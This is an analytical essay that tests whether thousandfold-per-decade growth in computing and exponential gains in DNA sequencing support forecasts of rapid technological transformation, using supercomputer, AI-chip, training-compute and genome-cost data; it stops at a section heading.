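# Do thousandfold-per-decade growth in computing power and exponential progress in biotechnology support a forecast of rapid technological acceleration?

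## The argument and the concepts it uses

Technological forecasting means estimating what machines and methods will be able to do, and when. Some forecasts are based on long-run growth curves. Computers have become faster and cheaper for over a century, and since about 2000 several writers have drawn similar curves for biotechnology, especially for the cost of reading DNA. They infer from these curves that changes at least as large as the Industrial Revolution are at most decades away. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this inference, and early forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) relied on its first step.

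The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Computing power grows about a thousandfold per decade.
2. Biotechnology improves exponentially too.
3. Financial crashes and wars only move the dates at which the curves reach a given point.
4. Faster tools produce faster change in science, medicine and the economy.

Conclusion: transformative change is near.

The first two premises concern things people can buy or build, such as operations per second and letters of DNA. The third concerns how growth in these quantities responds to shocks. Only the fourth connects this growth to results that people outside a laboratory or data centre would notice.

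### Where the argument came from

Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, based his forecast on the cost of making chips. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each component, up to the point where defects ruin too many chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that this number was doubling roughly every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. Thousandfold growth per decade was therefore part of the original forecast, but it referred to the number of components on a chip, which is a different quantity from speed, speed per dollar or the world's total stock of computing.

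Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that the yearly doubling had roughly held, and he broke the growth down by source. By that rule, complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s.

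The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote in chapter 3 of *Robot* that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines will arrive. He plotted speed per unit of cost for 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. He estimated that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s.

Kurzweil developed the same theme in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and in a talk printed in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) is the fullest short statement and contains versions of all four premises. He wrote that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. In his view this trend did not depend on Moore's law, because integrated circuits were the fifth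 technology to carry it, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and he expected a sixth to take over when chips reached their limits.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) complained that it was unclear whether "Moore's law" meant a doubling every year or every two years, and whether it referred to transistor density or speed. He proposed reserving the name for computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, or price-performance. Using a 12-month doubling time from recent data, he calculated a thousandfold increase in ten years.

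The extension to biology came from Robert Carlson, then a research fellow at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley. Carlson (2022) recalls starting in the summer of 2000 and phoning laboratories for rough estimates, because almost nobody had written the numbers down. When he submitted the resulting paper, *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies* (2003), a reviewer objected to being "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". Others soon spoke of "Carlson curves". He was wary of what they might do with them: Carlson (2005), in *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, denied that he was proposing a Moore's law for biology and described the plots as a way to convey changes in laboratory productivity. (He also guessed that they understated the changes to come, so this was no pessimist's caution.)

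In an undated text, Kurzweil wrote that the cost of sequencing one base pair, or letter of DNA, fell from $12 to under one cent within a decade. In an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013), he listed computation per dollar, memory per dollar, internet traffic, brain-scan data and DNA sequencing as products of one evolutionary process.

### Doubling times and factors per decade

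Some of these authors give doubling times and others give multiples over ten or twenty years. One formula converts between them:

factor per decade = 2^(10 / doubling time in years)

| Doubling time | Factor per decade | Factor over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1,000 | about 1 billion |
| 1.5 years | about 100 | about 1 million |
| 2 years | about 32 | about 33,000 |

The formula can also be rearranged to give the doubling time in years, which is 10 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the factor per decade. Kurzweil's DNA figures, a fall of at least 1,200-fold in ten years, correspond to a doubling time of just under one year.

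Doubling times of 12 and 18 months produce results that differ by a factor of ten over one decade and a thousand over three, though writers have often treated them as interchangeable. The yearly and two-yearly versions of Moore's law differ even more. The choice of doubling time has less effect on forecast dates. Bostrom's upper estimate of the computing power of a human brain was 10^17 operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach it by about 2015 with a 12-month doubling time and by about 2024 with an 18-month one.

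### Exponential, accelerating and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. Growing a thousandfold per decade means growing by about 100 percent a year. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, this growth is a straight line. The amount added each year still increases. If a quantity starts at one unit and doubles every year, it gains one unit in the first year and 512 in the tenth, so people can reasonably feel that things are speeding up even though the percentage rate is constant.

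In the strict sense, growth accelerates when its yearly percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, so the formula reaches infinity at a definite date.

In the table below, all three quantities start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time. The exponential quantity then keeps doubling every ten years. The accelerating quantity takes half of ten years for its second doubling, a third of ten years for its third, and so on. The hyperbolic quantity takes half as long for each doubling as for the previous one.

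| Value reached | Exponential | Accelerating | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 15 | year 15 |
| 8 | year 30 | year 18.3 | year 17.5 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 20.8 | year 18.8 |
| about 1,000 | year 100 | year 29.3 | just before year 20 |
| about 1 million | year 200 | year 36.0 | just before year 20 |
| infinity | never | never | year 20 |

The accelerating and hyperbolic columns are less than a year apart until the value reaches 8. They would be hard to tell apart from only three doublings of data, although only the hyperbolic formula breaks down, in year 20. Since no physical quantity becomes infinite, a hyperbolic fit can hold only up to some point before the date when the formula becomes infinite. Kurzweil's appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) includes equations of the hyperbolic type, but he prefers a double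 exponential (growth whose rate itself grows exponentially), which the accelerating column roughly follows.

For computing, Moravec and Kurzweil both claimed acceleration in the strict sense. In the caption to his graph in *Robot* (1998), Moravec points out that exponential growth would give a straight line and that his data bend upward. Kurzweil reported the same bend in a set of 49 machines. But premise one, as people usually state it, takes only the latest growth rate from those charts, a doubling every year, and projects it forward, which gives a straight line. For the acceleration to have continued, the doubling time would have had to fall below a year; at six months, computing would grow a millionfold per decade. If the acceleration stopped around 2000, growth would stay at a thousandfold per decade.

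At one point in the 2001 essay Kurzweil defines "accelerating" as "exponentially growing", but elsewhere he uses it to mean that the growth rate is rising, so the two are easy to confuse. He also held that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and from this he derived his claim that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He seems to have counted the first decade at twice the old rate, the second at four times, and so on up to the tenth at 1,024 times, which gives a total of 20,460 years. In the essay, then, computing per dollar grows a thousandfold in ten years, while progress per year only doubles. Premise four has to link these two rates.

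Kurzweil's argument relies on feedback, in which each generation of tools helps people build the next. He also expected the gains to spread well beyond computers. In *Expect exponential progress*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, he counted nanotechnology as an information technology, with capability doubling about every year, and looked forward to solar power cheaper than fossil fuels.

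### Level shift, rate shift and return to trend

Premise three is ambiguous because a growing quantity can respond to a shock in different ways. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a shock hits it in year 5, when it has reached 32.

- **Level shift.** Growth halts for two years and then resumes at the old rate. In year 7 the quantity is still 32, where the old trend would have reached 128. It stands at a quarter of its trend then and in every later year, and it reaches every later milestone two years late.
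- **Return to trend.** After the same two-year halt the quantity quadruples in each of the next two years. By year 9 it stands at 512, exactly where it would have been anyway, and later milestones arrive on time.
- **Rate shift.** Growth never halts but falls from 2 to 1.4 times a year. The quantity is at about one sixth of its trend by year 10 and about one two-hundredth by year 20. At the new rate a thousandfold increase takes about 20 years instead of 10.

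Two years after the shock, the quantity whose growth rate shifted stands at about 63, and the one that halted stands at 32. The rate shift is the worse outcome but looks milder for a while, which is a reason for caution in judging recent shocks.

If growth resumes at its old rate after a level shift, the delay equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings lost. A disaster that wiped out 90 percent of a quantity that doubles yearly would set it back about 3.3 years. The same loss in an economy that doubles every 25 years would set it back about 83 years. Much of the appeal of premise three is that fast enough growth turns even enormous losses into short delays.

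Advocates have usually claimed something stronger than that disruptions cause only a level shift. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, held that the Great Depression and both world wars had "no meaningful impact" on the trajectory. A Long Now Foundation summary of a Kurzweil talk (2005) reports that the dot-com bust left no visible mark on his curve of American e-commerce revenues. In Kurzweil's 2005 appendix, the economy snaps back to trend after recessions. The argument doesn't need these stronger claims, because a level shift of a few years would leave its conclusion nearly intact, while a large downward rate shift would not.

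Growth can also speed up. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found a major break in the trend of computer performance around the Second World War. Moravec's figures are consistent with an upward break. They show a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, so the doubling time fell from about four years to two. The timing alone does not show whether the war caused the change.

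### What counts as transformative change

Transformative change is change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. To make this testable, forecasters often require a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate of world output. That rate has been about 3 percent a year in recent decades, so the threshold is about 30 percent, which would cut the time output takes to double from 23 years to under three. Output would then grow about 14-fold per decade, far short of the thousandfold growth in premise one. In the 2001 essay, the economy's underlying growth rate doubles about every decade, so a tenfold rise would take some 33 years.

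Other forecasters define the threshold by what machines can do. Bostrom uses superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Kurzweil uses the Singularity, a vaguer threshold at which technological change is so rapid that it ruptures "the fabric of human history". The publisher's description of a later Kurzweil book dates the Singularity to 2045. Either threshold could be reached before output statistics moved much, because new machines take time to spread. Output growth could also rise a good deal without any single system that meets Bostrom's definition.

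The easiest threshold to extrapolate to is the date at which computers match the raw processing power of a brain. Moravec put that power at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second, while Kurzweil's essay puts it at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. If computing power doubles every year, this 200-fold difference changes the date by less than eight years, and Kurzweil made much the same point about errors in his own estimate. He also granted that human-level intelligence requires software as well as brain-scale hardware.

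## How fast computing power is growing

"Computing power" can refer to the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of one machine, the speed one dollar buys, or the total capacity an industry buys in a year. These quantities have grown at very different rates. The table gives a recent rate for each of five series. The AI figures come mostly from *Trends in AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models. The supercomputer figures come from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers that began in 1993.

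| Series | What it counts | Period | Growth per year | Factor per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Components on one chip, by the usual versions of Moore's law | a rule, with no fixed period | 1.41 to 1.59 times | 32 to about 100 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | Peak speed of the AI chips sold in a quarter, divided by their price in 2025 dollars | 2023–2025 | 1.49 times | about 54 |
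| Fastest supercomputer | Measured speed of the machine in first place | 2016–2026 | 1.37 times | about 24 |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | Combined peak speed of the AI chips sold | since 2024 | 2.5 times | about 9,500 |
| Frontier training compute | Total operations in the training of the largest language models | since 2020 | 5 times | about 10 million |

The last column shows the factor by which each quantity would grow in ten years if its rate held. For supercomputers and training compute, we can compare that factor with at least a decade of data. The two series on AI chip sales cover only two or three years, so their ten-year factors are extrapolations.

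### Transistors, clock speeds and number formats

The transistor series has the weakest basis in measurement, because the two growth rates given below for Moore's law are rules of thumb, not fits to the transistor counts of recent chips. Moore's revised forecast of 1975, a doubling every two years, gives a factor of 32 per decade. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) puts Moore's law at 1.59 times a year, which is a doubling every 18 months and a factor of about 100 per decade. Both rates fall short of a thousandfold per decade by a factor of 10 to 30. Only the yearly doubling that Moore reported for the years up to 1975 would be fast enough.

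For about three decades, shrinking transistors made chips faster without increasing their power use. The engineer Robert Dennard explained why in 1974. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 70 percent of its old size, and its voltage and current fall in the same proportion, the transistor takes up half the area, draws half the power (voltage times current), and switches about 1.4 times as fast. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run faster on the same power. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so chipmakers could hardly lower the voltage any further, and raising the clock speed made chips hotter.

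Chipmakers then used their extra transistors to put more processor cores on each chip. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the speed of a single core stagnated in the second half of the 2000s, while the speed of a whole processor kept rising by a steady 1.45 times a year because it had more cores. Only programs that can split their work into parallel parts benefit from the extra cores. Accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), take this parallelism further, with thousands of simple units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in training a neural network. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), 277 of the 500 systems had accelerators in June 2026, up from 255 six months earlier.

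Chips also run faster when they use fewer bits for each number. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak operations per second. Scientific computing traditionally uses 64 bits, but neural networks can work with much less precise arithmetic, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, developers now widely use 8-bit formats.

TOP500 also publishes results for a mixed-precision test, in which machines do much of the calculation with short numbers and recover full accuracy mathematically. The American supercomputer El Capitan runs 9.6 times faster on this test than on the standard one, and a SoftBank machine with Nvidia AI chips runs 24.4 times faster. LineShine, a Chinese machine without accelerators, runs only 3.6 times faster. Gains from shortening numbers will run out, however, because going from 64 bits to 8 takes three halvings, and three more leave a single bit.

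### The fastest supercomputers

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, a test called Linpack. Speed is measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per second. A petaflop machine performs 10^15 per second, and an exaflop machine performs a thousand times as many. The figures below up to 2025 come from *Fastest supercomputer by year*, a list of yearly record holders, and the 2026 figure is the TOP500 speed for LineShine.

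| Decade | Fastest machine at the start | Fastest machine at the end | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2003 | 0.000124 petaflops | 0.0359 petaflops | about 290 |
| 2003–2013 | 0.0359 petaflops | 33.9 petaflops | about 940 |
| 2013–2023 | 33.9 petaflops | 1,194 petaflops | about 35 |
| 2016–2026 | 93.0 petaflops | 2,198 petaflops | about 24 |

The speed of the top-ranked machine rises in jumps, so the growth factor depends on which years are compared. The factor for 2015 to 2025 is 51, for instance, because the leader in 2015 was a Chinese machine that had been at the top since 2013. But the slowdown appears regardless of the years chosen. The factor is between about 290 and 1,650 for every ten-year period ending in 2014 or earlier, and between 24 and 63 for every one ending in 2021 or later.

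The rest of the ranking slowed too. Strohmaier and colleagues found that performance grew by a factor of 1.91 a year up to 2008. After that, the last-ranked machine improved by a factor of only 1.55 a year, and the average machine slowed similarly from 2013. They calculated that 11 years of growth would now multiply performance by about 100, down from about 1,000.

By 2020 Strohmaier's estimate was lower still. Fulton (2020), in *Top500*, reports a conference talk in which Strohmaier put growth since 2013 at about 1.4 times a year, or a thousandfold in about 20 years. Growth since then has closely matched that estimate. The combined performance of the 500 machines rose from 2.43 exaflops in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020) to 19.57 exaflops in November 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026). That is an eightfold increase in six years, equivalent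 to doubling every two years, or a thousandfold increase in 20.

Growth slowed because the number of processors in new machines began rising more slowly. Strohmaier and colleagues measured this number separately from the speed of each processor, leaving out machines with accelerators. Speed per processor grew by a factor of 1.45 a year both before and after 2008, but the number of processors grew by a factor of 1.29 a year before 2008 and only 1.07 afterwards. Over a decade, faster processors multiply computing power by about 41. Adding processors multiplied it by 13 at the old rate and multiplies it by 2 at the new one. So supercomputing came close to thousandfold growth per decade partly because laboratories kept buying bigger machines.

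Explanations for the slowdown differ. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling, while Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, stresses electricity, since a laboratory that has used up its power supply must either build a new facility or wait for more efficient chips. Tight budgets after the financial crisis and, lately, the AI industry's demand for hardware have probably contributed too. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) announced only 27 new systems, the fewest ever.

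Supercomputers have become much more energy-efficient. Tianhe-2, the fastest in 2013, drew about 17.8 megawatts, and LineShine draws 42.2. LineShine is 65 times as fast on 2.4 times the power, so it does about 27 times as much work per unit of electricity.

Critics of Linpack object that few scientific programs resemble it. Strohmaier and colleagues compared Linpack speeds with those of programs that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding performance on real scientific applications. On average, the winning programs ran at about half the Linpack speed of that year's top machine. Their speed grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, compared with 1.89 for Linpack. The ranking was therefore a fair guide to the growth of useful speed up to 2014.

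It may be a worse guide now. TOP500 publishes a second test, HPCG, which depends much more on how quickly data moves between memory and processor. LineShine is five times as fast on Linpack as Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led in 2020, but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG.

### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Epoch AI's series on speed per dollar is the fairest test of the thousandfold claim as Kurzweil and Bostrom stated it. Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. It finds that speed per dollar grew about 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as much computing speed after 1.7 years and about 54 times as much after ten. The 90 percent interval runs from 36 to 66 percent a year, or from about 22 to 159 times per decade, so even the upper end is only about a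 sixth of a thousandfold increase.

Three years is a short period, and the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year over the first six quarters, until mid-2024. Over the last six, it roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the period chosen, and only the last six quarters match the thousandfold-per-decade rate almost exactly.

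A comparison over a longer period supports the average. In Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in some nine years, which is again 49 percent a year. This comparison covers only two chips, however. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a lower historical rate of about 30 percent a year, or a factor of only 14 per decade.

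Two features of the measure affect the result.

- It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip gains nothing just by switching to shorter numbers. Someone who counts operations of any length gets a faster rate. If developers went from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers within one decade, the factor of 54 would become about 216, which is still well below a thousand.
- Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI prices these at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably pay more, so this part of the data looks somewhat too good.

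All of this concerns peak speed on specification sheets. Real programs often run much slower, because of memory, networking or software.

### AI computing power sold and used in training

Epoch AI measures the total computing power of AI chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of an Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that performs 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

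In these units, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, at a factor of about 6 a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The level of sales is also uncertain because chipmakers do not publish consistent figures. In Epoch AI's database, the upper end of most 90 percent intervals is about twice the lower end.

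These figures are for sales. When sales growth slows, growth in the total stock slows later. This lag helps explain why Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months (growing about 3.3-fold a year), even though sales have grown more slowly than that since 2024. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation.

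Training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model, grows fastest of all. It rises when a developer runs the same chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 5 times a year since 2020 for the largest language models, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Over a decade, that range would compound to a factor of 1 million to 60 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports similar growth, 4 to 5 times a year, for notable AI models going back to 2010. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

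The most recent figures in this series are less certain than the early ones. Leading developers often keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI sometimes has to infer it from a model's benchmark scores. There is little data of any kind on closed models released after early 2025.

The growth comes from using more chips at once, using better chips, and training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because at some point a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks overall growth could slow after 2027 for this reason, unless developers compensate with more chips.

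### Better chips and more spending

Computing power sold equals performance per dollar times dollars spent. If sales of computing power grow 2.5 times a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, spending must account for the rest:

2.5 = 1.49 × 1.68

On this estimate, spending on AI chips grows about 68 percent a year. The estimate is rough because the first rate covers the period since 2024, the second covers 2023 to 2025, and the two rates use slightly different measures of speed, but other figures are close. In Epoch AI's quarterly table, chip spending totals about $22 billion for the first quarter of 2024 and $60 billion for the last quarter of 2025, or growth of about 76 percent a year. The big cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year.

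The table assumes that spending on chips keeps growing by a factor of 1.68 each year. Spending was $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $240 billion. The table also assumes that world output was $110 trillion in 2025, based on Epoch AI's description of $1 trillion as almost 1 percent of world output, and that it grows 3 percent a year.

| Year | Yearly spending on AI chips | Share of world output |
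|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.24 trillion | 0.2% |
| 2028 | $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 2030 | $3.2 trillion | 2.5% |
| 2035 | $43 trillion | about 30% |

So the world could afford the first few years of this growth but not the last few. Chips are also only part of the cost. If servers, buildings and power equipment doubled it, AI would take up nearly 60 percent of world output by 2035. The result depends heavily on the growth rate because the growth compounds over ten years. At 1.56 times a year, the actual growth between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, chip spending reaches about $20 trillion, and at 1.76 it reaches almost $70 trillion. Even the lower figure is about a seventh of world output, spent on a single type of product.

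If spending on chips instead stayed at a constant share of world output, the computing power sold per quarter would grow about 73-fold per decade. Most of that growth would come from the 54-fold improvement in chips, and the rest from a larger economy.

The same problem is more severe for training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the cost would multiply about 276,000 times in ten years. If a frontier run costs $100 million today, one in ten years would cost about $28 trillion.

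Frontier developers can outgrow the rest of the industry for a time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, they'll hold about 80 percent after five years. After that they can grow only as fast as total supply. Continuing to quadruple each year would then require total AI investment to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

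Someone who expects transformative change could reply that the economy will grow faster and that AI revenue will pay for the chips. Recent figures give this some support: Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But the thousandfold growth of computing was supposed to be evidence that faster economic growth was coming. Somewhere in the 2030s, computing power can keep growing at 2.5 times a year only if that faster economic growth has already begun, so extending the curve that far assumes part of the conclusion.

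### Power, construction time and chip supply

The physical limits could bind earlier than the financial ones. Electricity is the most obvious. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw over 10 gigawatts by themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared the total with the peak demand of New York State. The largest single sites are approaching one gigawatt, which is about what Simon (2025), in *Exponential Technologies*, estimates for all 500 machines on the TOP500 together, overheads included. (His slides also cite a much higher figure, 4.6 gigawatts, from a report on cryptocurrency mining.)

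More efficient chips reduce the need for power without removing it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year. If the computing power of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, their demand for electricity then grows about 1.75-fold a year, or roughly 270-fold in a decade. Starting from a demand equal to New York State's, AI chips would then need about 270 times as much electricity as the state. This estimate is again rough, but even if it were five times too high, supplying that much power by 2035 would not look achievable.

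Construction time limits how quickly computing power can grow in response to demand more than it limits the total. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so builders have already started on most of the very large sites that could open by early 2028. The largest known site today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The largest that Epoch AI expects by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach between 5 and 6 million by then. The known plans therefore imply slower growth, although Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power and may be missing some large projects.

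Chips are also scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing power was in tight supply and that GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. But supply can jump. In the third quarter of 2026 the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, around 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled in three months.

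None of these limits implies that growth will stop abruptly, and Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030. There is much more reason to doubt that growth of 2.5 times a year will last another full decade than to doubt that it will last another three or four years.

### Where the thousandfold claim holds

Training compute has grown faster than a thousandfold per decade since about 2010, and at its current rate it grows a thousandfold in a little over four years. AI computing power sold per quarter has also grown faster than a thousandfold per decade since at least 2023, close to the start of the available data, and at its current rate it grows a thousandfold in about seven and a half years. The performance of the fastest supercomputers grew by close to a thousandfold per decade from the mid-1990s until about 2013, and has grown far more slowly since.

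Chip performance per dollar is growing more slowly than a thousandfold per decade. At 49 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 17 years. Kurzweil and Bostrom both reported yearly doublings for the late 1990s. The recent data can't show whether they were right, but growth in computing per dollar has clearly not accelerated from that rate, as Kurzweil expected it would. This is a problem for the premise of thousandfold growth per decade, because growth in performance per dollar is the kind that could continue for decades without higher spending. The measures of computing power that now grow faster than a thousandfold per decade do so because companies raise their spending by a large percentage every year.

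## How fast reading and writing DNA is getting cheaper

The claim that biotechnology improves exponentially rests mostly on the falling cost of sequencing DNA, which means reading the order of its chemical letters, or bases. Advocates also cite the cost of synthesis, which means making DNA with a chosen sequence. Both costs are measured in dollars per base, so the fair comparison in computing is AI chip performance per dollar, which has recently grown at a rate of about 54-fold per decade.

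### Two ways of reading DNA

Current machines cannot read a genome from one end to the other, so laboratories break the DNA into fragments, read each one, and use a computer to work out how they fit together. The cost depends mainly on how many fragments a machine can read at once.

Until 2007 the large American centres used Sanger sequencing. The laboratory copies a fragment many times and mixes in a few altered bases that stop the copying wherever they land. This produces copies of every possible length, each ending in a base that a coloured dye identifies. The machine sorts the copies by length in a thin tube and reads the last base of each in order. Each tube holds copies of only one fragment at a time, and even a large machine reads at most a few hundred fragments at once.

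The machines that replaced it are massively parallel, which means they read many DNA fragments at once. With machines from Illumina, the American company that came to dominate the market, the laboratory spreads the fragments over a glass surface called a flow cell. Colour-coded tags then attach to the bases, and a laser and a camera record the colours one base at a time for every fragment, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) describes. Modern machines read billions of fragments this way. Because the fragments share the same chemicals and photographs, packing more of them onto the surface makes each base cheaper to read.

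### The cost of a genome since 2001

The US National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds from 2001 to 2022. Its cost per genome is a calculation, because for much of that time the centres were mostly sequencing other things, such as chimpanzees, honeybees and tumours. NHGRI took the cost of reading a million bases and multiplied it by the size of the human genome and by the coverage, which is the average number of times a machine reads each base. In September 2001 a million bases cost $5,292 and the assumed coverage was six:

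3,000 million bases × 6 × $5,292 per million = about $95 million

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 12,300-fold in the ten years to October 2011, far more than a thousandfold, reaching $7,743 according to the full series in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. By 2022 it was $525, according to the copy of the data described in DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio's table ends at $562). The drop from $7,743 to $525 was 15-fold in ten and a half years, or about 13-fold per decade.

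Even the first decade was very uneven. The last column below shows what each period's rate would amount to if it lasted ten years.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Fall | Equivalent factor per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 13-fold | about 70 |
| Oct 2007 – Oct 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 923-fold | about 26 million |
| Oct 2011 – Apr 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 1.8-fold | about 6 |
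| Apr 2015 – Oct 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 3.4-fold | too short to say |
| Oct 2015 – 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 2.4-fold | about 4 |

The break after October 2007 came from a change of method. NHGRI's figures are for Sanger machines up to that month and for massively parallel ones from January 2008. The cost fell 21-fold in one year and kept falling quickly as the new machines improved. The decline then nearly stopped, with a genome costing $5,901 in April 2012 and $5,731 in October 2014. The smaller drop in 2015 came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that its chemistry was largely unchanged and the gain came from running many instruments in parallel.

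NHGRI's chart of sequencing costs includes a line for Moore's law, drawn as a doubling every two years, or 32-fold per decade. Sequencing costs have fallen more slowly than that line since 2011. They have been far below it since 2008, and the gap remains because they fell faster than the line in the four years before 2011. This gives the impression that sequencing is still improving faster than computers.

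Some features of the series make the fall look smaller than it was. The parallel machines produce shorter reads than Sanger machines, typically 75 to 150 bases instead of 500 to 600, so NHGRI raised the assumed coverage from six to 30. This made the fall in the cost per genome five times smaller than it would otherwise have been. The cost of a million raw bases, which doesn't depend on coverage, fell about 4,400-fold between October 2007 and October 2011, from $397 to 9 cents. The figures also aren't adjusted for inflation, as Our World in Data notes. US consumer prices rose by roughly 65 percent over the two decades, so adjusting for inflation would turn a total fall of 180,000-fold into one of about 300,000-fold. That change is small compared with the differences between periods.

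What the estimates cover also makes the fall look bigger. The 2001 estimate was for a genome assembled from scratch, while estimates since 2008 have been for one that a computer aligns to the existing human reference sequence, which took years of public spending to produce. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the $1,000 genome is really a "$1000 alignment". NHGRI includes the cost of labour, chemicals, overheads and instruments (spread over three years), but leaves out quality control, alignment, the search for genetic variants and interpretation of the results.

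### Prices in 2025 and 2026

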